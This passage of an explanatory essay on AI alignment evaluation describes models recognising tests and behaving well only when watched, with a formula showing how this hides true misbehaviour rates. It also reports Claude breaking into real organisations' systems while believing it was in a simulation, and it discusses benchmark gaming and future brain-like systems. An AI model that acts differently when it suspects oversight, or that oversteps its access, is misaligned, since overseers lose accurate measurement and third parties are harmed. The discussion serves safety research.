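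Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, which are a share r of all tests, and misbehaves at a rate b in the rest and in real use. The test will then measure a rate of

$$m = (1-r)\,b.$$

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, a measured rate of 0.5% means a true rate of 5%. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate is.

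This has been a practical problem since at least 2025. The speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests and had realised it was being tested. According to Kutasov and colleagues, a perfect score from that model is also doubtful because Anthropic had trained it on situations resembling the blackmail test. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models without this training. In March, METR (2026) named test recognition as its main concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that such recognition may be more common than it believes, and that models may have forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts and are hard to find.

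A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

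People disagree about what these cases mean. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from the letter. The misconfiguration does explain how Claude reached real systems. But a model that shows less restraint in what it takes to be a simulation will be dangerous whenever it mistakes a real system for a simulated one, and training models on thousands of simulations gives them good reason to expect another.

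Cotra adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether its values have improved or training has only taught it to do well on the benchmark. Safety researchers can keep new tests secret, as ARC Prize does with its puzzles, but they also need tests that a very capable model can't tell apart from real work.

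### If the next systems are different

All the alignment training described so far was done on language models. If overcoming the limits takes a new kind of system, some of that work may not apply to it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues this in a pair of essays, *Foom & Doom* (2025). He thinks language models will not become superintelligent, but a system that learns more like a human brain eventually will. In his view, language models are fairly nice mainly because they imitate people, whereas a brain-like system would get its goals from reinforcement learning. People are kind partly because evolution gave them innate social drives that act as rewards. Nobody knows how to write such rewards for a machine, so Byrnes expects a brain-like system to be ruthless by default. He also expects the shift to such systems to be sudden, which would leave little time to redo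 the safety work.

Anthropic's results support part of this. The documents and stories in *Teaching Claude Why* worked by changing which characters the model had learned to imitate, and that method can't work on a system that doesn't learn by imitation. The CoinRun network is closer to what Byrnes fears, since it learned from rewards alone and learned the wrong goal.

However, the premise looks less likely than it did in 2025, because language models have since proved famous conjectures and learned unfamiliar games. A new system may also keep a language model as one of its parts, as many hybrids already do. And some safety work never depended on language. Experiments with CoinRun showed that a little of the right variety in training can correct an agent's goal, and limits on what an agent can access apply to any agent. Byrnes could fairly answer that such limits are least useful against a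 system much more intelligent than the people who set them.

If AI systems do the research that produces the new design, they could also work on making it safe. But finding the missing idea and making the design safe would both require good judgement about a kind of system unlike any in their training, and the results on *TASTE* suggest that they lack that judgement even for current systems.

Continual learning is a smaller change that could cause trouble sooner. It might remove one of the main limits on a model's usefulness, but the model in use would no longer be the one the developer had tested. A model that spent a year in an office where everyone cut corners might learn to cut them too, and *Emergent Misalignment* suggests that the habit might spread beyond that office's work.
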